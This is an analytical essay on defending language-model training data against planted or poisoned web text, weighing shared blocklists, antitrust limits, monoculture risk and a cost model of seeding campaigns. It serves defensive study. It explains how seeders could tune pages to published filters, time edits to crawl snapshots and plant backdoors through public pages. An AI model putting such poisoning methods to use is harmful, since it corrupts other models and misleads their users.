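| Seeded text | no agreed one | low for copies, high for reworded text | none | very limited |

The law addresses planted training data in one place, the EU's AI Act, which will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It does not require developers to tell one another what they find. Of the missing conditions, an operator is probably the easiest to supply, since Spamhaus and the clearinghouses are existing examples. A definition is harder because the seller's article and a hospital's article can differ only in whether they are true.

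### What AI developers already exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. The agreement focused on risks to national security and public safety, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

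A backdoor planted through training data could reasonably count as a vulnerability under such an agreement. A campaign to make chatbots recommend migraine capsules fits much less well, since it threatens customers' money and health rather than national security. Members keep their exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever discussed seeded text.

Developers also share an interest in stopping distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about competitors in China that did this without permission. Cooperation is easier against distillation than against seeding, because each developer can see the suspicious accounts in its own records and loses business directly if a cheaper copy of its model appears. Still, the exchange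 suggests that these rivals can work together against an outsider when the harm to each of them is plain.

Two other arrangements have a wider membership. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, including the poisoning of training data. MITRE also accepts anonymized incident reports from companies. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings among operators of critical infrastructure.

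Developers could use the Forum, the catalog or the planned center to warn that someone had planted a backdoor. As publicly described, none of them is set up to circulate lists of seeded pages. Developers would have to create a separate system for that or persuade the Forum to extend its agreement.

### Antitrust and information-sharing law

A developer acting alone can drop almost any website from its training data, but agreeing with competitors to do so creates legal risk. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone.

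Rivals who cooperate with good intentions can still violate antitrust law. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to sell dresses to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that the copying was wrong, but the Court held that this did not entitle competitors to punish it together. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court limited automatic condemnation to certain boycotts, typically by groups with market power or control over something competitors need. For other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

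The supplement seller doesn't compete with AI developers, so excluding him would be easier to defend than excluding a rival. The legally risky entries would be pages that promoted another company's chatbot. A federal appeals court considered a similar problem in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), in which one maker of security software had labeled a competitor's product a threat. The court ruled that the legal immunity for blocking objectionable material does not cover blocking a competitor to harm it.

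The US antitrust agencies have been friendlier toward the exchange of technical information. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share cyber threat information under its rules. The act followed two decades of efforts to get companies and the government to exchange warnings, including a 1998 presidential directive that authorized an FBI center for the purpose.

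Three parts of the act limit its use against seeding:

- A cybersecurity threat has to be an action that the First Amendment does not protect. A false article can be protected speech, although fraudulent advertising is not.
- The threat has to endanger the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. A violation of a website's consumer terms of service is not enough by itself.
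- The act states that it does not permit boycotts.

A report of software that breaks into websites to plant text would probably qualify. A report of a backdoor might too, if a court accepted that planting one through a public web page is an unauthorized attack on the model. A report that only identifies a site as promoting useless capsules almost certainly would not.

Developers who want to share data for years also can't plan on having the act's protections. The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress restored it that November for only a few months, and it has depended on short extensions since then.

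The FTC has turned against some joint exclusion lists. In 2025, it set conditions on a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. The merged company may not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, though it may still follow an individual advertiser's wishes. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, sued the FTC in 2026, arguing that the order's wording kept Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings and that the agency was punishing NewsGuard for its opinions.

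The order concerns advertising, but a shared list of "unreliable" sites for AI training would look much like the lists it targets. Government involvement could create a different problem, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. A rule requiring government suppliers to use a blocklist would therefore be safer if the government had no say in what was on it.

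EU law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission treats collective boycotts as a serious restriction. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. A list of dated captures with a reason for each would be more likely to meet the necessity condition than an agreement to exclude whole domains. Developers who exclude a network like Pravda can also point to EU sanctions as an outside definition, which the United States lacks.

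### Security work or a boycott of lawful speech?

Developers who want a shared list can argue that they would be doing what mail providers have done for decades. The seller can still publish his article, the page stays online and in Common Crawl, and nobody has a right to a place in a company's training data. Developers already use a public list to exclude pornography and malware, and this has not reduced competition between them. A shared list could also increase competition, since small developers cannot afford investigators and would otherwise train on text that large ones had learned to remove.

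One objection to a shared list is that only a few companies supply the chatbots that most people use. If they all dropped the same source, its claims could become much rarer in chatbot answers, and its owner might never find out why, whereas a blocked spammer at least gets an error message. The list could also expand from sites that deceive crawlers to sites that somebody considers misleading. GIFCT had a good reason to widen its criteria after Christchurch, but the change shows that a list's original limits can change. Governments and large advertisers would have strong motives to get their critics listed.

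Which argument is stronger depends mainly on why a page is listed. Entries based on conduct, such as cloaking or using software to post thousands of comments, are close to Spamhaus's rule about consent. An investigator can document them without deciding whether a claim is true, and the same test applies to a hospital and a supplement seller. Entries based on what a page says are much closer to the advertising lists that the FTC objects to, and each developer would be wise to make those decisions on its own. A list based only on conduct would cover less. It could include the seller's automated comments under other people's articles, but not the calm, false article on his own site.

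## Does concentration favor attackers or defenders?

Developers who share an archive, its filters and a list of known campaigns also share any mistakes in them. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. They have argued since the 1990s about how dangerous it is in software. More recently, other researchers have raised the same question about algorithms that screen job applicants.

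### Monoculture in software

The best-known warning about concentration is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Because nearly all computers had the same flaws, worms such as Slammer, which copy themselves from machine to machine, did not have to guess much about their next target. Spare computers protect an organization against random breakdowns, but if they run the same software, the worm infects them too. *CyberInsecurity* concluded that only using different kinds of software would limit the damage.

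The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of a popular product its "monoculture penalty" and gave two reasons for it. Attackers prefer common products, and infections spread faster among them. The first reason clearly applies to seeding, because a planted page is worth more to the supplement seller with every developer who uses the archive. The second mostly does not, since the page does not copy itself from one developer to the next. It can spread through a corpus that a developer publishes, or through chatbot answers that people post online, but both routes are slower than a worm.

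One of the seven later had doubts. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, found three flaws in the argument:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and networks. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Diversity costs money. One system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less skilled staff have set up.
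- Two or three variants add little. A network that uses several systems is also open to attacks on any of them.

All three apply to training data. Developers who start from the same archive end up with partly different pages because they use different extraction programs. A small developer that built its own pipeline for the sake of variety might well build a worse one. And a developer that mixes several corpora is exposed to the mistakes in each. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, gives the formula for this kind of exposure. If each of y computers has a chance x of infection, the chance that at least one becomes infected is

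1 − (1 − x)^y

If each of a company's 5,000 computers has a 1 in 7,200 risk of infection, there is an even chance that at least one computer will be infected. Similarly, a developer that combines five corpora, each with an independent 4 percent chance of containing a particular planted page, has an 18 percent chance of getting that page.

### Monoculture in algorithms

Sharing can also lower the quality of decisions when nobody is attacking. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two employers who take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each can rank them with its own algorithm or a more accurate public one. Under some conditions, each employer does better with the public algorithm whichever one the other uses. But the two people hired are better on average if both employers use their own algorithms, because two independent rankings contain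 more information than one.

That result depends on the second employer being unable to hire the person the first one took. Two developers can both train on the same good page, so sharing a quality classifier does not harm them in that way. But it leaves the group with fewer independent checks, even though each developer chose sensibly. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that, in that model, monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither model includes anyone who studies an algorithm to find its errors, as a seeder does.

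Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider this kind of gaming in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Tuning an application to one algorithm raises its score there a lot and its other scores not at all, while real improvement raises every score a little. Gaming therefore works better when there is only one algorithm. They propose combining many algorithms into an "ensemble" that averages the scores. Suppose a seeder tunes a page to one of ten classifiers and gains 50 points on it. The average rises by only 5 points, whereas making the page 10 points better on all ten would raise it by 10.

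Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether ensembles are practical in hiring. Ensembles are easier to build for training data, because the public classifiers cost little to run. But a seeder can also download all ten and tune a page to their average score.

Shared failures are also hard for any one developer to notice. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure them with a ratio:

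H = share of cases that every system gets wrong ÷ product of the systems' separate error rates

If the systems fail independently, H is 1. For seeding, an error would be a planted page that gets into the corpus. If two developers use identical filters that let in 4 percent of planted pages, H is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 × 0.04), or 25.

The researchers trained small models on tasks such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people in the same dataset. Models with shared records generally failed the same people more often, though in some comparisons the difference disappeared or reversed. Average error rates were almost the same in both setups, so they did not reveal these shared failures. Likewise, a developer that measured only how many planted pages got through its own filter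 would not learn whether the same pages got through its rivals' filters.

Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on a shared model, CLIP, failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch on the photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning quirks of one small collection. So a broad shared source may sometimes cause fewer joint failures than a narrow one. However, none of these experiments involved planted data.

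### Why one archive may be easier to defend

The 2003 warning about Windows also contains an argument that concentration can help defenders. Geer and colleagues worried more about millions of home computers, which nobody could guard completely, than about unique targets such as air traffic control, which a society can identify and concentrate its defenses on. Common Crawl has features of both, since it is a single, well-known archive, but its text comes from tens of millions of domains and anyone can add to it by publishing a web page.

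With a single archive, developers can share the results of one search for seeded text. Ten private crawls would need ten searches, each by a team that could see only its own company's pages. Developers can also pool their budgets and search old crawls again before each training run, using methods developed after those crawls.

Outsiders can help with defense too. Most of what is publicly known about planted text in web-scale corpora comes from people who could download Common Crawl or a corpus made from it. Baack criticizes how developers use the archive but also credits it with making language models easier to scrutinize.

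The US Air Force faced a similar choice in 2007, when it was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the findings of a workshop on the security risks. (This is Fred Schneider of Cornell, not Bruce Schneier.) The report distinguishes three kinds of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a computer. A monoculture reduces these, because experts can prepare one setup carefully.
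- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because one flaw affects every computer.
- Trust attacks exploit one computer's trust in another. Diversity can make these worse, because an attacker who breaks into the weakest system may be able to reach the rest.

Configuration, technology and trust attacks have rough equivalents in seeding. A careless comment setting in one developer's pipeline resembles a configuration mistake, and experts could fix that setting for everyone in a shared tool. Rewording a page until it passes a popular classifier resembles a technology attack. Planting a page in a borrowed corpus exploits trust in whoever filtered the corpus.

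The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead but add artificial diversity, in which software randomly rearranges how each copy of a program stores its data. An attack written for one arrangement will usually crash another copy instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination a "very sensible defense".

### When does a campaign pay?

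A simple model shows what each side gains from concentration. Suppose a campaign costs the supplement seller k, and he gains v from each developer whose model learns to recommend his capsules. N developers train on the same archive. The chance that somebody detects the campaign, and that all of them remove it before training, is d. The campaign pays if

N × v × (1 − d) > k

To deter him, the developers therefore need

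d ≥ 1 − k ÷ (N × v)

Suppose v is $10,000 and k is $50,000. With ten developers, d must be at least 50 percent. With twenty, it must be at least 75 percent, because the same campaign could earn the attacker twice as much.

If each developer instead had a completely separate source, and getting into each one cost the seller another 5, he would spend 5 to gain at most 1 every time. No attack would be profitable, even if nobody looked for planted text. In this version of the model, the campaign is profitable because the developers share an archive.

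But ten developers together can also do more detection than one. Suppose each developer's contribution catches a fixed percentage of the campaigns that all the others miss. The table compares the detection rate needed with the rate the group would achieve.

| Developers | Detection needed | Achieved if each contribution catches 5% | Achieved if each contribution catches 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
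| 5 | 0% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 75% | 64% | 88% |
| 40 | 87.5% | 87.1% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 90% | 92% | 99.5% |

At 10 percent per contribution, the campaign does not pay, whatever the size of the group. At 5 percent, it pays when there are between 8 and 41 developers. Smaller groups are not worth attacking, and larger ones can afford enough detection. With these values of k and v, about 7 percent per contribution is the minimum needed to make the campaign unprofitable at every group size.

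Each time the number of developers doubles, the share of campaigns they can tolerate missing halves, so pooled detection keeps up only if doubling the budget at least halves the share missed. In the 5 percent column, going from ten developers to twenty cuts that share by less than half, from 60 to 36 percent, but going from twenty to forty cuts it by more than half, to 13 percent.

All of this assumes that every developer contributes. If ten free-riders join a group of ten contributors, the seller's potential gain doubles but the detection budget stays the same.

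### Where the model is too simple

The model's case for separate sources assumes that the seller pays the full cost again for each one. But private crawlers read the same public web, so several may find the same article without further work from him. Reaching another source might still require him to pay for links that attract its crawler or wording that suits its filter.

Separation favors the attacker if the first source still costs 5 but each additional one costs only 0.25. Ten sources then cost 5 + 9 × 0.25 = 7.25. If each developer works alone and catches 10 percent of campaigns, the seller reaches nine of the ten developers on average and makes a profit of 1.75. If the same developers share one archive and pool their detection, he pays only 5 but reaches 3.5 of them on average, and loses 1.5.

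Separate sources would deter the attacker only if each additional one cost him at least 0.44, about 9 percent of the cost of the first. Nobody seems to have measured the actual cost. It may be close to zero for comments on popular pages, which many crawlers visit anyway.

Some seeders are also willing to lose money. The Pravda network kept publishing after the EU sanctioned the company behind it, and a government may accept losses that no supplement seller would. The main concern with such a seeder is how many models learn the claim, whether or not the campaign makes money.

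Pooling findings still helps here. If ten developers each have an independent detector that catches 10 percent of campaigns, all ten will miss a given campaign 35 percent of the time, whether or not they share findings. In the other 65 percent of cases, at least one developer finds the campaign. If it doesn't share the finding, it protects only itself, and most of the others still train on the planted text. Sharing the finding keeps that text out of all ten developers' training data. Sharing can do harm only indirectly, for instance if developers neglect their own detection or seeders learn from the shared list what to avoid.

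A more serious problem is that detectors can fail together. Suppose that 20 percent of campaigns are so careful that no existing method finds them. Then d cannot exceed 80 percent, and with more than 25 developers using the archive, a campaign is worthwhile for the attacker however much the developers spend on existing methods, so they would need a different kind of evidence.

Developers may also overestimate d if they measure it on past campaigns. The Air Force workshop concluded that a capable adversary is unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones still work, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Finding every Pravda article shows only that a detector can catch a network that publishes openly on a limited number of domains. Seeders who lose that option will try something else, and the detection rate will probably fall.

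### Who moves last?

Whoever acts last can respond to what the other side has done. A seeder has this advantage when a filter is published, because he can test his page against it. On his own site, he can keep changing the page until CCBot requests it.

An attacker's advantage is greatest when he knows exactly when the copying will happen, as with Wikipedia's snapshots. The snapshot process goes through the articles in a documented order, and Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict to the minute when each article would be copied. Common Crawl does not publish its queue of addresses, so it would be much harder for an attacker to time a comment so that it is copied before a moderator deletes it.

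Once the crawler has captured a page, the seeder can no longer change that copy, but developers can keep inventing new tests for it until training begins. They could run a detector built in 2027 on a crawl from 2025, and the seeder would have written the text without knowing about that detector. The seeder can adapt to it only in later crawls.

Waiting before training on new text can be a defense. Suppose investigators find 10 percent of the remaining campaigns each month. After seven months they will have found 52 percent, enough to deter the seller in the example with ten developers. The drawback is that the training text is seven months old. Developers could exempt established news sites from the wait or let the chatbot search for recent events, though searching also exposes it to planted pages.

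The developers' advantage ends when training starts. After that, the seller can ask the finished chatbot about migraine and learn something about whether his pages got through. This feedback is slow, at roughly one answer per model, and doesn't show which page worked. But if a developer publishes its whole corpus, he can look up every page he planted and see which versions survived, though he can use that knowledge only for his next campaign.

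### Three ways to organize the defense

In the simplest arrangement, each developer has its own private crawl and detectors. Alternatively, all developers could use one archive and one common filter that they fund together and publish. The Air Force workshop's advice suggests combining the two. Developers would share a public archive, dated labels and a list of known campaigns, while each ran its own secret detectors, different from the others', and reported what it found.

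The table applies the earlier numbers to ten developers whose detectors each catch 10 percent of campaigns. It also assumes that a seeder who can test his pages against the published filter reduces its detection rate from 65 to 30 percent, though the 30 percent figure is a guess.

| Design | Developers reached without testing | Developers reached after testing | Seller's cost | Does the campaign pay? |
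| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone separate | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.25 | yes |
| One common, published filter | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5 | only after testing |
| Common layer, private detectors, shared findings | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | no |

The combined design does best because it pools what the detectors find without publishing how they work. But the table shows the best case, in which every developer reports its findings before any of the others start training. If only some report and everyone can read the reports, at least seven of the ten must report to make the campaign unprofitable. With six, the seller reaches 5.1 developers on average and makes a small profit. The four who do not report are also slightly better protected than the six who do, because each benefits from the six reporters' detectors as well as its own.

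The private detectors need to differ in ways the seeder can't predict. Artificial diversity in software also depends on random choices that stay secret. Developers could apply the same idea with little extra work by training their detectors on different examples, choosing different cutoff scores or examining a random selection of hosts more closely in each crawl. But small random changes will not help if all the detectors rely on the same kind of evidence.

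A common filter spreads its mistakes to every model, and separate filters or a list with reasons would limit that. But mistakes in a common filter are easier to trace. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring, which is easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many interacting ones.

Baack's call for developers to rely less on a few derived corpora, such as C4 and Pile-CC, fits the combined design fairly well. It would keep the shared archive but reduce the number of developers who share each filter's mistakes. He also thinks that, in the long term, relying less on Common Crawl and more on curated datasets could reduce bias and harm. Schneier's objection that two or three variants add little applies here, because a second popular corpus filtered with nearly the same classifier would add hardly any variety.

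### Small developers and languages with little text

Large companies would benefit most if everyone worked separately, because they already have crawlers and can pay investigators. According to Baack, researchers and smaller companies that could not have collected terabytes of web pages themselves built the most open models. Without a shared archive, many of them would have to buy data, borrow it or give up.

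Small developers are also easier targets in some respects. Those who publish their data and tools show seeders which sources they use and what kind of text passes their filters. Graf and colleagues point out this risk but note that nobody has established how much the extra information would help an attacker. Asking small developers to keep their data secret would be a poor solution, because outsiders would lose access to the corpora they can audit most easily.

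Large developers lose little by protecting small ones. Suppose ten large developers are worth 1 each to the seller and ten small ones are worth 0.1 each. Adding the small ones raises the seller's potential gain from 10 to 11, and the detection rate needed to deter the seller from 50 to about 55 percent. The shared findings take almost no effort to copy, and the small developers may notice campaigns that the large ones missed.

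Languages with little online text are exposed in a different way, as the share of state media among Uyghur pages showed. A thousand planted pages make up 0.001 percent of a language's pages if the corpus has 100 million of them, but 0.5 percent if it has 200,000. Graf and colleagues therefore consider such attacks particularly worrying for groups that train models in languages other than English.

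In the deterrence model, a smaller language lowers the campaign's cost, k, because the seeder needs fewer pages. Suppose a campaign in such a language costs 0.5 and three developers include the language. If it has so few speakers that each developer is worth only 0.4 to a commercial seeder, deterrence requires a detection rate of 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or 58 percent. If a government cares about those speakers as much as the supplement seller cares about his English-speaking customers, each developer is worth 1 and the required rate is 83 percent. Fewer investigators can read the pages, so the actual detection rate is probably lower than in English.

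Pooled work would help these languages most if it used evidence that does not depend on the language, such as link patterns, the dates sites appeared, and differences between what crawlers and visitors see. These look much the same in Uyghur as in English. People who know the language must still read the suspicious pages, and developers could jointly pay them to do so.

More honest text would also help, since doubling it roughly halves the share that a given number of planted pages takes up. But Baack argues that Common Crawl's automated discovery of pages makes it less likely to include content from digitally marginalized communities, and he suggests letting people propose changes to the crawl. Speakers of a small language could then nominate sites they trust. Someone who reads the language would have to check the list, because a seeder could nominate his own sites too.
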